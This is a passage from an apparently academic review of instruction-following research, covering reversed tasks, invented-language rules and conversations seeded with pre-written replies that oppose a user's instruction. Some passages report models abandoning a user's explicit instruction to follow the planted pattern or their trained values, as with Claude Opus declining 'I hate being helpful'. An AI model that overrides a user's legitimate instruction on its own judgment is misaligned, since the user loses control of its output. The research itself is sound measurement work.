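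*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) found a larger difference in coding agents, models that carry out programming tasks by editing files and running commands. To identify the agents' defaults, the researchers ran tasks with a rule withheld, and used their own judgement where those runs gave no clear evidence. They then scored 12 models on 256 rules. All 12 scored 3.6 to 7.4 points lower on rules that opposed the defaults than on the full set.

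That comparison understates the difference, because the full set includes the opposing rules. They account for about half of the verdicts, so the average gap of 5.8 points implies a gap of roughly 12 points between opposing rules and all the others. Difficulty may again explain part of this gap, because Huang and colleagues did not match the two groups for difficulty. They also labelled each rule once for all models, so a rule that opposes the usual default may match a particular model's default.

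These results suggest that recent models follow most instructions that oppose their defaults, though they do modestly worse on them than on other instructions. This is strong evidence that habit isn't the full explanation. It is weaker evidence on whether models use a general mechanism or separate skills, because developers train models on many kinds of formatting and coding rules. Measuring how much of the loss comes from convention requires paired tasks with a control for competence.

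### Whether reasoning reveals or supplies compliance

Models in *Inverse IFEval* did better when they used a reasoning mode, writing out intermediate reasoning before answering. Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 54.22 in English in its Thinking version and 40.28 in its Instruct version, which answers directly. The difference is larger for the five types that tell a model to do something unconventional. The table below averages the published scores, using the corrected question counts.

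| Items | English, Thinking | English, Instruct | Chinese, Thinking | Chinese, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight types | 54 | 40 | 71 | 43 |
| Five types that require a departure | 62 | 36 | 78 | 38 |
| Other three types | 39 | 48 | 57 | 54 |

The Thinking version's 14-point advantage in English combines a gain of 26 points on unconventional instructions with a loss of 9 points on the rest. Most of the loss comes from question correction, where the Thinking version scored 6 and the Instruct version 35, and the gap was similar in Chinese. A more obedient model might well choose from the options it was given, so the loss is compatible with better instruction following.

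Alibaba trained these two versions differently and released them separately, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. The paper also reports tests of a single version of Doubao-Seed-1.6 in three settings. The model did best when it always reasoned, and worse when it never reasoned or when it decided for itself whether to reason. In Chinese, letting the model decide was even worse than never reasoning, and the paper offers no explanation except that this setting needs more work. The comparison within a single version makes it likely that reasoning itself improves compliance.

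There are two possible explanations for that improvement. Reasoning may reveal an ability the model already has. If so, the model can turn "no lists" into a suitable response, but when it answers at once, the convention shapes the response before the instruction has its full effect. Alternatively, reasoning may give the model a new way to comply. If so, the model can't get directly from an unusual instruction to a suitable answer, but it can write "the user wants one continuous paragraph, so I will avoid numbering" and then follow that plan, which is closer to what it was trained to do.

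The authors lean towards the second reading in the conference version. They propose that reasoning helps a model interpret the instruction, plan the answer, draft and check a response, and recall relevant information. They took these ideas partly from earlier work on other tasks and did not test them by altering the reasoning. Planning should matter most when a task involves counting, such as getting exactly five answers wrong. But the scores by type show that reasoning also came with a gain of 36 points on English formatting items, many of which require no counting. On those items at least, reasoning seems to help a model resist its convention.

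The paper also reports a result that favours the first reading. The authors sampled 32 responses to each question from each of five models and kept only each model's highest-scoring response. Four of the five models then reached or approached a score of 90, so the authors conclude that the models are capable of the tasks.

This is weaker evidence than it appears. A model that complies in only 7% of attempts will comply at least once in 32 attempts about 90% of the time, because 1 − 0.93³² ≈ 0.90. A rare success may show that the model can produce the response, but not that it has a dependable process for producing it. Judging errors also accumulate. If a judge wrongly passed 2% of bad responses, independently each time, a model that never complied would still pass nearly half of the questions. Only one of the five models, Kimi-K2, answers without reasoning, so the experiment provides little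 evidence about what models can do without it.

Gao and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B, which was already reasoning, an extra paragraph of general advice to identify every constraint, plan a simple structure, leave out anything unrequested, and check the answer before giving it. The share of responses that met all three of their constraints rose from 52.8% to 65.2%. A stricter score, which counts a departure from the default only if the model succeeds at it in every instruction that requires it, rose from 40.3% to 46.1%. The advice did not explain how to meet any particular constraint, so the model was already able to meet more of them than it did with its ordinary reasoning.

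Neither reading explains all the results. Models show some ability when they reason that they don't use when they answer directly, but these studies did not establish whether the written plan is necessary. Researchers could test this by deleting every mention of the instruction from the reasoning and letting the model continue to its answer. If the model still complied, its compliance would not have depended on the plan. They could also give a plan to a model that answers directly and see whether it then does as well as the model that reasons. If so, the direct model's difficulty would lie in turning the instruction into a plan, which it could do only by reasoning.

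Until someone runs such tests, anyone who claims that a model follows instructions should specify whether reasoning was on or off. A user who always has reasoning on may not care which interpretation is right, since the response follows the instruction either way. It matters to a developer who turns reasoning off to save money, because a model that complies in one mode may not comply in the other. Reasoning doesn't guarantee compliance either, since Doubao-Seed-1.6 was in its reasoning mode when it gave five correct answers instead of one.

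### The comparison with IQ tests

Few people need an answer with exactly six typos. The paper acknowledges this but argues that its items measure how well a model's instruction following generalises beyond its training, just as IQ test items can measure intelligence despite differing from everyday problems.

The comparison does justify using artificial items. A test of whether an instruction's content affects the response needs requests that training has not covered, and those will often be strange. It therefore doesn't matter if nobody would make such a request in practice.

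It does not justify treating the overall score as a measure of one general ability. For IQ tests, that interpretation depends on evidence that people who do well on one kind of item tend to do well on others, and that scores predict performance outside the test. *Inverse IFEval* offers no evidence that its scores predict how models handle the unusual requests of real users. Its eight types test initiative, attention and spelling as well as obedience, so the average could rise for several unrelated reasons.

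The comparison also depends on the items being unfamiliar to the model. The authors expect that suitable training would raise scores substantially, and developers can now train on the published questions or write similar ones. A person who has practised hundreds of IQ puzzles may score higher without becoming more intelligent. Similarly, a model trained on requests for typos and wrong answers could learn a separate skill for each, and its score would no longer indicate how well it follows new kinds of unconventional instruction.

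## Reversed tasks and invented rules

A paired design provides the matched control that *Inverse IFEval* lacks. It gives a model the same input twice, once with the task's standard instruction and once with a reversed one. The standard result shows whether the model can do the task. If a model picks the right answer to a science question when asked for it, and picks it again when told to choose a wrong one, ignorance can't explain the second response.

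### Asking for the wrong answer

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, applied this design to three tasks. The reversed instruction asked for an incorrect option on multiple-choice questions, the opposite label in sentiment classification (labeling a text as positive or negative), and twice the correct answer on arithmetic word problems. The researchers used three datasets per task and three wordings of each instruction. They tested five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, from 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters, with reasoning mode off.

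Their main measure is the Instruction-Following Failure Rate (IFFR). It takes the items that a model solves under the standard instruction, and gives the share on which the model still produces the normal answer under the reversed one. If y is the correct answer, and s and r are the model's responses to the standard and reversed instructions, then

IFFR = P(r = y | s = y).

The test includes only solved items because a model that can't do the task rarely gives the correct answer, and so would appear to follow the reversed instruction. A model that does the usual task regardless of the instruction should have a failure rate near 100%. The table gives the average over the three wordings, in per cent.

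| Dataset | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-Middle (reading, four options) | 95.72 | 97.97 | 80.74 | 25.09 | 4.15 |
| ARC-Challenge (science, four options) | 79.75 | 92.06 | 36.06 | 20.06 | 0.53 |
| OpenBookQA (science, four options) | 70.63 | 83.64 | 30.80 | 15.73 | 1.38 |
| Multi-class Sentiment | 95.71 | 89.80 | 29.45 | 20.04 | 2.74 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 93.57 | 84.14 | 36.83 | 49.92 | 8.63 |
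| FinancialPhraseBank (financial news) | 97.67 | 94.06 | 32.54 | 57.29 | 2.38 |
| MAWPS (arithmetic) | 60.83 | 24.21 | 25.23 | 4.19 | 5.61 |
| Calc-asdiv-a (arithmetic) | 60.14 | 24.18 | 29.73 | 6.31 | 1.41 |
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 60.69 | 21.51 | 19.91 | 5.19 | 17.73 |

The smallest models mostly gave the normal answer on the multiple-choice and sentiment tasks, while the largest almost always gave a different one. Farajidizaji and Raina conclude that solving a task and following an instruction about it are distinct abilities, and that the gap between them narrows as models get larger.

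Although the failure rate fell overall, it rose between 0.8 and 2 billion parameters on all three multiple-choice sets. Much of that rise could come from the larger model's better knowledge, with both models ignoring the reversed instruction. The 0.8-billion model answered 64.95% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly. If it knew some answers and guessed the rest at random, about 18% of its correct answers were lucky guesses. A model that ignored the reversed instruction, and guessed again wherever it didn't know the answer, would then have a failure rate of about 86.5%. The same calculation gives about 94% for the 2-billion model, because it knew more of the answers.

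The averages also hide large differences between wordings. The 9-billion-parameter model averaged 57.29% on FinancialPhraseBank, but the standard deviation across the three wordings was 47 points, so the best and worst wordings must have differed by at least 82 points. The model therefore obeyed at least one wording most of the time and mostly ignored at least one other.

MultiArith is the main exception to the fall at the largest size. The 27-billion-parameter model solved 97% of these problems normally, yet it returned the original answer instead of its double on 17.73% of them, against 5.19% for the 9-billion-parameter model. Habit could explain this, but so could a failure to carry out the final doubling step. The prompt allowed only the final answer, so without reasoning the models had to solve the problem and double the result before writing anything. A matched control, such as a problem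 whose story ends with a doubling, would help to distinguish these explanations.

### What the failure rate misses

A low failure rate shows that the model avoided the normal answer, but it could have done so without following the instruction. Random guessing hits the normal answer 25% of the time with four options and 50% with two. If a model gives the normal answer on a share a of the items, guesses at random on a share b, and obeys on the rest, its failure rate is a + b/4 with four options and a + b/2 with two. The 9-billion-parameter model's 25.09% on RACE-Middle could mean that it obeyed on three quarters of the questions, or that the reversed instruction confused it and it guessed at random on all of them.

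For multiple-choice and sentiment items, the researchers compared the scores each model assigned to the permitted letters or labels as its first token and took the highest-scoring option as its answer. This forced choice avoids errors in extracting an answer from free text, but it makes confusion harder to notice, because it records a valid choice even when the model would have written a refusal, a question or nonsense.

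The doubling task counts a failure only when a model gives the normal answer. If the correct answer is 12, the instruction requires 24, but a reply of 17 also passes. The small models' results on MultiArith are therefore weak evidence that they followed the instruction. The 0.8-billion model solved only 8.70% of the 180 problems, or about 16, and the 2-billion model about 11, so both will often avoid the normal answer by getting the sum wrong. The failure rate fell from 61% for the smaller model to 22% for the larger, even though the larger was no better at the problems.

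A stricter score would require one particular response. For arithmetic, the checker would accept only 24 and would count 12 separately from all other numbers. For multiple choice, the instruction could ask for the option after the correct one, going from D back to A. A model following habit would then choose the correct option, and a model following the instruction would choose the next one, while random picks would spread over all four. If the other two options together received 10% of the answers, random picking would account for about 20% of all answers. The researcher would also have to check that the model can carry out the shift when it doesn't conflict with habit, and compare several responses to each prompt, since a single correct answer may be luck.

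The published averages allow one such check for sentiment. A model that reverses its judgement should give the *true* label when that judgement was mistaken. The 27-billion-parameter model misjudged 9.76% of the Multi-class Sentiment texts under the standard instruction. Under the reversed instruction, it gave the true label for 9.99% of all texts. Texts it had judged correctly account for about 2.5 points of this (2.74% of the 90.24%). The other 7.5 points must come from texts it had misjudged, so it switched to the true label on about 77% of those. Picking at random would give 50%, and repeating its usual answer would give close to zero. This is good evidence that the model formed a judgement and then reversed it.

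The study doesn't show that the process is general. All the reversals are short and familiar, and developers may well have trained the models on requests for wrong or opposite answers. It also tests only one family of models, and the largest of them is small compared with the leading commercial systems.

### Modifying the answer

*KCIF* (Murthy, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), published two years earlier, already used strict scoring. It took questions from five benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning and told models to do something simple with the correct answer, such as print it in capitals or backwards, write a number in words, or add one to it. For the competence control, the model printed only the letter of the correct option. A response passed only if it matched the required text almost exactly, so a confused answer could not be mistaken for following the instruction. The models wrote out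 their reasoning first, which gave them room for the extra step.

Scores still fell sharply. OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the right letter for 81% of the questions, but when it had to modify the answer, its score fell by an average of 36% relative to that figure. The score of Meta's Llama-3.1-405B fell by 41%, and that of the small Qwen2.5-1.5B by 90.5%. GPT-4o's score fell only four points when it had to print the text of the correct option instead of its letter, so most of its loss came from the modifications.

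Because the tasks have a fixed set of answers, a program can also sort many of the failures. Choosing the wrong option counts as a knowledge error, even if the model modified it correctly. Printing the right option unmodified counts as an instruction error. Murthy and colleagues found that the strongest models made few knowledge errors but many instruction errors. The number of instruction errors does not measure habit alone, because it includes failed attempts to follow the instruction as well as the unmodified answers that habit would produce. For example, the program records an instruction error when a model alternates capitals and small letters as told but starts with the wrong one. Printing a phrase backwards is also hard for a system that processes text in multi-letter tokens, so a model may try to do it and fail.

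Some of the instructions did not apply to the question. For example, a model told to add one to a numeric answer, and to print any other answer as it is, should print "none of these" unchanged. A model that answered only from habit would also do this, so the instruction should not lower its score. Yet scores on such items fell by 5% to 20% in models of all sizes. These failures must have a cause other than habit, such as the model applying the instruction where it doesn't belong or losing track of the task. They show that an instruction can affect a model's output without the model following it.

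### Swapped and flipped labels

Li, Yan and colleagues tested reversed tasks before either of these studies, in *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation* (2023). They changed the words that a model had to use as labels. (A "verbalizer" is the mapping from a true label to the word that the model should output.) When a film review was positive, a natural instruction asked for "positive", a neutral one asked for an arbitrary word such as "foo", and an unnatural one asked for "negative". The tests used nine datasets with two labels each, and 100 examples for every mapping.

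The neutral labels are a useful control because the model has to apply an unfamiliar mapping, but one that doesn't conflict with any convention. The strongest models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, did almost as well with neutral labels as with natural ones. When the true label names were swapped, ChatGPT and GPT-4 fell to about 50% on average, the level expected from random guessing.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 averaged near chance because they followed the swapped labels almost perfectly on some tasks and almost always gave the conventional labels on others, not because they were guessing. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, ChatGPT did one point better with the labels swapped and GPT-4 only five points worse. On SICK, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, their accuracy fell by 96 and 99 points, so they must have given the conventional label nearly every time.

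Li and colleagues suggest that swapped labels are harder to follow when the task needs more reasoning. Telling the models to think step by step helped greatly on the sentence-inference tasks and raised both models above chance overall, but ChatGPT still scored 16.8 points and GPT-4 24.3 points below their results with natural labels. Difficulty doesn't fully explain the results, because ChatGPT handled swapped labels well on one set of paraphrase questions and badly on another. A general mechanism that depends only on difficulty would be unlikely to produce this pattern. Habit can't be the full explanation either, because GPT-4 followed the swapped labels on film reviews. The results fit better with separate skills, or with a shared process that some conventions overrode. *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) later applied the design to models that also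 process images.

In a related test, the model has to infer the reversed rule from labelled examples in the prompt, all with their labels flipped. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) scored the responses against the true labels, so a model that follows the flipped examples gets low accuracy. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with normal examples to 22.5% with flipped ones, where perfect flipping would have given 9.7%. Small models barely changed their answers. Fine-tuning on instructions made models worse at following the flipped labels. Google's PaLM models reached accuracies as low as 31%, while their instruction-tuned versions never fell below chance.

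That last finding concerns examples more than instructions, and Li and colleagues showed that instruction-tuned models could swap labels on some tasks when the prompt stated the rule. The loss was also reversible. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further training on arbitrary labels restored the ability to follow flipped ones, although that training contained no flipped labels. Small models still have trouble with the task. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), their answers on two sets of film reviews matched the flipped labels about 52% of the time, which is close to chance. The paper also reports a "semantic override rate" of zero, but this is uninformative because the rate counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped label, which no answer can do.

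### The Inverse Scaling Prize

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes the eleven winning entries and gives four likely causes. One cause, a "strong prior", is close to habit, in that the model relies on memorised text instead of following the prompt's instructions. In a task called Resisting Correction, the model must repeat an ungrammatical sentence exactly. In Memo Trap, it must complete a well-known phrase with an ending other than the familiar one. If habit grows stronger as models memorise more text, scale alone could make such failures worse.

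That prediction did not hold in general for later models. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that performance on six of the eleven tasks fell as models grew, then recovered in the largest ones. When the prompt included one worked example, none of the eleven tasks showed a continuing decline. This second result is harder to interpret, because the example may have clarified the instruction or may only have given the models a pattern to copy.

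*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reran nine of the tasks on newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and varied how much the models reasoned. With more reasoning, most models improved on most tasks, and all of them improved on Resisting Correction. The trends on the strong-prior tasks as a group were mixed, so extra reasoning helps in many of these conflicts but does not reliably resolve all of them.

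### Rules for invented languages

A reversed task still has a familiar answer, which the model only has to avoid or transform. Invented rules can take a model further from anything in its training data. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* challenges the strong "stochastic parrot" hypothesis, which holds that a model's output reflects only surface patterns in text, such as which tokens tend to occur together. A group at the University of Vermont described fictional languages to language models without giving any example of the required output. Each description called for a response that would be very unlikely given the surface patterns of ordinary text.

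They tested GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B with and without reasoning, OLMo 2, and a base version of Llama 3, with 50 responses to each rule. They predicted the direction of the results for three families of rules.

The first family consists of three story prompts. Two contain the same list of rare letter pairs, but only one of them tells the model to write in a language built from those pairs. The third is a baseline that asks for an ordinary English story and omits the list. The instruction affected GPT-4o's stories far more than the list alone did. The rare pairs made up a median of 0% of the letter pairs in its baseline stories, 0.2% when they merely appeared in the prompt, and 57% when the prompt told it to use them. Llama showed no reliable difference between the two prompts that contained the list.

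For the double-verb rules, the models had to add an irrelevant verb beside each main verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". A second version of the prompt specified that the added verb should be unrelated in meaning. The group predicted that the paired verbs would be less similar under the second version, and measured similarity using numerical representations of word meaning. Similarity fell in all five set-ups. This is a directional test, because one requirement became more specific while most of the instruction stayed the same. The models also marked fewer verbs correctly under the second version, so following one requirement better may have led them to follow another less well.

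The translation rules have answer keys. In one rule, "-qw" marks the past tense in the source language but the future in the target language, where "-jx" marks the past. A model that copies the endings will therefore get the tenses wrong. The rule combines about fifteen such requirements, covering vocabulary, word order and tense. All five set-ups produced translations closer to the key than random strings were. This is a weak test, since a response made of fragments copied from the prompt might also pass it.

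A harder rule removes this shortcut, because the correct translation shares no characters with the prompt. For example, where the prompt has "two", the answer needs "2". On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, Qwen with reasoning had a median of 0.65, and GPT-4o came next with 0.06. OLMo and Llama scored 0. Qwen without reasoning did no better than GPT-4o, so most of Qwen's score depended on reasoning.

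Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation. The group searched eight large training corpora for 19 strings from their prompts and answers and found only one, in unrelated contexts. Qwen with reasoning also produced some translations that exactly matched the key, which requires tracking who owns what and when events happened while nearly every symbol changes. These results are strong evidence that surface patterns don't explain all of a model's output.

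The study claims only that such behaviour exists in some models under some conditions. It reports the first part of a larger project. A copying error left one of the story prompts with two wordings instead of three. The five set-ups differ in too many ways to show what makes a model good at the task. The group examined only outputs, so they can't tell whether a model that failed misunderstood the rule or understood it but couldn't produce the unfamiliar text. A competence control, such as asking the model to choose the correct translation from several candidates, would help separate these cases.

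The decline on the harder translation rule matters most for deciding between separate skills and a general mechanism. The rule has only slightly more requirements, about seventeen instead of fifteen, but it uses unfamiliar symbols for familiar functions such as spacing and punctuation. The group suggests that models learn these functions together with their usual forms and have trouble expressing them in any other way. Separate skills tied to familiar forms would produce this decline, but a general mechanism might too if the task were harder, since tokenizers split unusual strings into more pieces and give the model more steps in which to make mistakes.

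## Instructions set against a pattern in the conversation

Researchers can adjust the strength of a pattern in the conversation, which they can't do in a reversed task, where the competing response comes from training. Suppose a user tells a model to answer every question with "USA", but the transcript shows the assistant answering "EU" once, ten times or fifty times. The instruction is equally easy to follow in each case, but the model's tendency to answer "EU" should grow with each repetition. Researchers can then measure how many earlier "EU" answers the transcript can contain with the model still following the instruction.

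Here the instruction competes with models' tendency to continue a pattern, which they learn in pretraining. Answering "EU" is not a convention, since no model answers ordinary questions that way by default. The survey *Large Language Model Instruction Following* (2023) cites earlier work in which models given a few worked examples relied on them and disregarded the written definition of the task.

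### The design

Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, tested 13 models on conversations that set an instruction against a pattern. The user's first message told the model to show a behaviour T in every answer, and asked the first question. The next N assistant turns, written in advance, all showed a different behaviour P. The model then answered a new question freely. N took twelve values from 1 to 50, with 35 sets of questions for each value, and the models always generated their most likely next token.

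Five instructions required the same output for every question. One of these instructions set "USA" against "EU". The other four set "I love being helpful" against "I hate being helpful", and "The earth is round" against "The earth is flat", with each sentence serving once as the instruction and once as the pattern. A checker accepted only the exact text. Eight more instructions required a task, such as translating each question into Russian when the earlier turns were in French, writing code in JavaScript instead of Python, or adopting a casual persona instead of an academic one. Programs identified the languages, and model judges scored the personas.

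The table shows average compliance over the twelve values of N, and the first N at which compliance was 50% or lower.

| Model | Fixed outputs, average | Fixed outputs, turns to half | Tasks, average | Tasks, turns to half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | never | 70% | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 50 | 57% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
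| Gemma-3 12B | 26% | 3 | 32% | 4 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 2 | 54% | 11 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 11% | 2 | 22% | 3 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 8% | 2 | 38% | 6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4% | 2 | 42% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |

With fixed outputs, the averages range from 1% to 99% and have little relation to scores on standard benchmarks. The paper's text reports better results than its table. According to the text, nearly all models complied at high rates after one opposing turn, and six were still above 50% after three. In the table, four models were at or below 50% after one turn, and only four stayed above 50% through all three.

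No test left out the opposing turns entirely (N = 0), so it is unclear whether those first four models would have followed the instruction without them. Gemini 2.5 Flash might have just answered the question. For other models, the result after one opposing turn shows whether they could follow the instruction at all. OLMo 3.1 gave the required fixed output 85% of the time after one opposing turn and never after sixteen, though the output was no harder to write. If a general mechanism's success depended only on difficulty, the rate would not have fallen like this.

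It could decline if a shared process for following instructions competes with another process that continues patterns. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models examples in a prompt as evidence that accumulates, with each new example adding a little less. The paper does not study conflicts with instructions, but its model suggests a formula for them:

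P(comply) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − bN^(1−α)))).

Here a is the strength of the instruction when nothing opposes it, b is the weight of the opposing turns, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the effect of each additional turn shrinks. Compliance is 50% where bN^(1−α) equals a. Two models could therefore have the same turning point even if one follows instructions more strongly, because that model might also copy patterns more readily. A test with N = 0 would help tell them apart because it measures a directly.

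### Agreement with trained values and known facts

Claude Opus 4.6 complied 87% of the time when a fixed-output instruction agreed with its trained values or known facts, and 6% when it conflicted with them. "I love being helpful" and "I hate being helpful" are equally easy to write, so difficulty can't explain the gap. The model's overall average of 49% implies that it gave "USA" about 60% of the time. Its training therefore seems to have both raised compliance with instructions that agreed with those values or facts and lowered compliance with instructions that conflicted with them.

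The comparison can't show whether Opus held on to agreeable instructions or avoided copying disagreeable text, because it always paired each sentence with its opposite. Testing "I love being helpful" against a neutral pattern such as "EU" would help distinguish the two explanations.

The effect also varied by model and type of output. The gap was 28 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 22 for GPT-5.2 without reasoning, but most other models showed almost none, often because they nearly always or nearly never complied. When the models instead had to express a like or dislike of being helpful in longer answers, Opus's gap shrank to one point, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 followed the "dislike" instruction 51 points *more* often than the "like" one. Agreement with training can therefore determine whether a model follows an instruction, but it did so only in some of these cases.

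### Why tasks resist longer

Average compliance was 43% on tasks and 27% on fixed outputs. Tasks make a model attend to each question, and they produce varied answers. To find out which mattered, Camassa and Shiller ran two follow-up tests on three models. A classification test required the model to read each question and answer "science" or "humanities", while the answer in every earlier turn was "economics". A random-facts test required a few sentences on animals or geography, whatever the question was, while the earlier turns covered the other topic.

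| Average compliance | Gemma-3 27B | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed outputs | 8% | 10% | 99% |
| Classification | 20% | 17% | 93% |
| Random facts, animals required | 40% | 94% | 73% |
| Random facts, geography required | 42% | 79% | 51% |
| Original tasks | 38% | 57% | 70% |

For Gemma and GPT-5.2, reading the question did little to raise compliance, while varied output raised it to the level of the original tasks or above. The authors conclude that resistance comes mainly from variety rather than from engagement with the question. They suggest that identical replies activate simple copying circuits, which find earlier text that matches the current text and repeat what came next. They did not test this by examining the models' internals, but *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that agents attend strongly to their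 own previous responses and tend to imitate them.

Llama 3.3 shows the opposite pattern. It almost always complied when the output was a single word or fixed sentence, but much less often when it had to write varied facts. The authors say its near-perfect scores left little room to see an effect, but 51% is far from perfect. The random-facts replies were also longer and more natural than the single-word labels, so variety was not the only difference. Repeating the same long paragraph in every earlier turn would test whether variety matters apart from length.

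### Reasoning and training stages

Two models were also tested with reasoning mode on. Average compliance for Nous Research's Hermes-4 70B rose from 2% to 68% on fixed outputs and from 4% to 60% on tasks. GPT-5.2's rose from 57% to 92% on tasks.

The figures for GPT-5.2 on fixed outputs are inconsistent. Without reasoning, its average is 10% in the main table but 17% in the table on reasoning. With reasoning, it is 64% in that table, 65% in the text and 53% in an appendix. Whichever figures are correct, reasoning raises the average by at least 36 points, from 17% to 53%. The text and tables also disagree about tasks. According to the text, the version with reasoning fell to half at 43 turns, but in the tables the version without reasoning did so, and the version with reasoning never fell to half.

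Reasoning did not always lead to the right output. In one example, eight pre-written turns had answered "EU" in place of "USA". Hermes-4 correctly wrote that these answers were mistakes and that its own response should be "USA", but then answered "EU". In another, it had to say "I hate being helpful" after eight turns of the opposite, but it guessed that its programming prevented negative statements and continued the pattern. The authors print only three such examples and don't report how often they occur.

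They also compared OLMo 3.1 at three stages of training. When one turn opposed the instruction, the model gave the required fixed output 43% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 85% after preference training. On tasks, compliance rose from 30% to 94%. Averaged over all values of N, preference training raised compliance from 4% to 11% on fixed outputs and from 4% to 22% on tasks. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards left both averages unchanged, although it directly trains compliance with constraints. This suggests that meeting a constraint and resisting an opposing pattern are partly separate abilities. But the evidence comes from one model, and preference training helped mostly in short conversations, since compliance with fixed outputs was zero at every stage of training by sixteen turns.

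Something in Meta's training made Llama 3.3 far more resistant than other models to repeated fixed outputs. The authors suggest that Meta may have emphasised obedience to the system prompt, a message in which a developer sets the model's general behaviour. That explanation doesn't fit their design well, because their description of the method puts the instruction in the user's message, although one of their diagrams puts it in the system prompt.

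### Whether following the pattern is a reasonable reading

A user who asks for Russian, receives French, and then asks forty more questions without complaint may have accepted French, and a human assistant might reasonably continue in it. Hermes-4 reasoned this way after 43 French turns, concluding that the original request was probably a mistake. If a model continues in French for this reason, it is still responding to what the user wants, and the test counts a sensible inference as a failure.

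This objection is plausible for long conversations, but it doesn't fit how quickly compliance with fixed outputs fell. Nine of the 13 models were at or below 50% within three turns, and a user who asks another question after one or two wrong answers has given little evidence of changing their mind. The objection also doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 without reasoning abandoned "USA" almost at once but kept following task instructions for about forty turns, since the user was equally silent in both cases.

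Camassa and Shiller tested the objection more directly. They told six models that the earlier answers were pre-written, that the pre-writing would stop at some point, and that the models should always follow the original instruction. If the models were only inferring that the user had accepted "EU", this notice should have restored most of their compliance. This test used random sampling, with 15 trials for each value of N.

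| Model | Without notice | With notice |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 14% | 54% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 8% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 11% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 52% |

Five models improved, so some of their failures may have come from misreading the user's wishes. But the notice also repeated the instruction, which alone could have helped. Three of the five still complied less than half the time, so a reasonable misreading can't explain most of their failures. Llama's compliance fell by almost half. The authors attribute this to noise, but chance is very unlikely to produce such a large fall from a perfect score, even with 15 trials. The notice described the "EU" answers explicitly, and Llama may have treated that as a request to continue them.

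Another possible explanation is that models lose track of an instruction as the conversation gets longer. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that models drift from an assigned persona towards their ordinary behaviour as a dialogue gets longer, even without planted replies that contradict the persona. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026), a small Qwen model was told to answer only in French for eight turns while the user wrote in English. The share of French fell only from 90% to between 81% and 87%, but the model's own French replies would have reinforced the instruction. Camassa and Shiller had no control with neutral turns, so their main results don't separate the effect of length from the effect of the pattern.

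Another of their experiments makes forgetting a less likely explanation. Just before the final question, they asked each model to predict whether it would give the required output or the one that fit the pattern, and they named both outputs. This reminded the model of the required output, yet average compliance remained 27%. GPT-5.2's compliance rose from 10% to 33%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 41% to 14%.

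Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated the effect of a conversation's length from the effect of its content in a related arithmetic task. Models looked up a number for each word the user gave and kept a running total. The researchers fixed the number of earlier turns and varied the share of the model's previous answers that were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Very large models coped well with long, error-free histories but still became less accurate when the history contained errors. A user is unlikely to have come to prefer wrong totals, so the acceptance objection doesn't apply here. Qwen3 models with reasoning on were unaffected even when all their previous answers were wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning had made these models aim to complete the task correctly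 instead of continuing the earlier text, or that deleting the reasoning from earlier turns had weakened the influence of those turns.

Ordinary conversations rarely contain such consistent deviations. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, took 2,973 conversations in which users revealed a task bit by bit, and replaced the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". Final scores rose by only 0.027 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller sample, filler as long as the original replies helped almost as much as the short filler, so the improvement did not come from shortening the conversation. The researchers also replaced single replies in 237 conversations where performance had dropped. In 63.7% of these, at least one replacement improved the result, but some of those improvements could be luck because there were about six attempts per conversation.

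## The same requirement in different words

Unlike tests with planted replies, rewording tests don't give the model anything to copy instead of following the instruction. A user who writes "answer using exactly eight words" wants the same thing as one who writes "do not use more or fewer than eight words", so a model that acts on an instruction's content should comply equally often with both. This property is called rewording invariance.

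### What must stay fixed

A fair test has to hold more than the meaning constant. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), versions of a prompt measure the same thing only if they share the task, any inserted material, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the scoring method. Asking for a numbered option instead of a lettered one changes more than the wording, as does replacing the instruction with an irrelevant or misleading one. The system prompt should also stay the same, because some models' scores fell by up to 8.2% when Dong and colleagues used it to describe a user's background and interests.

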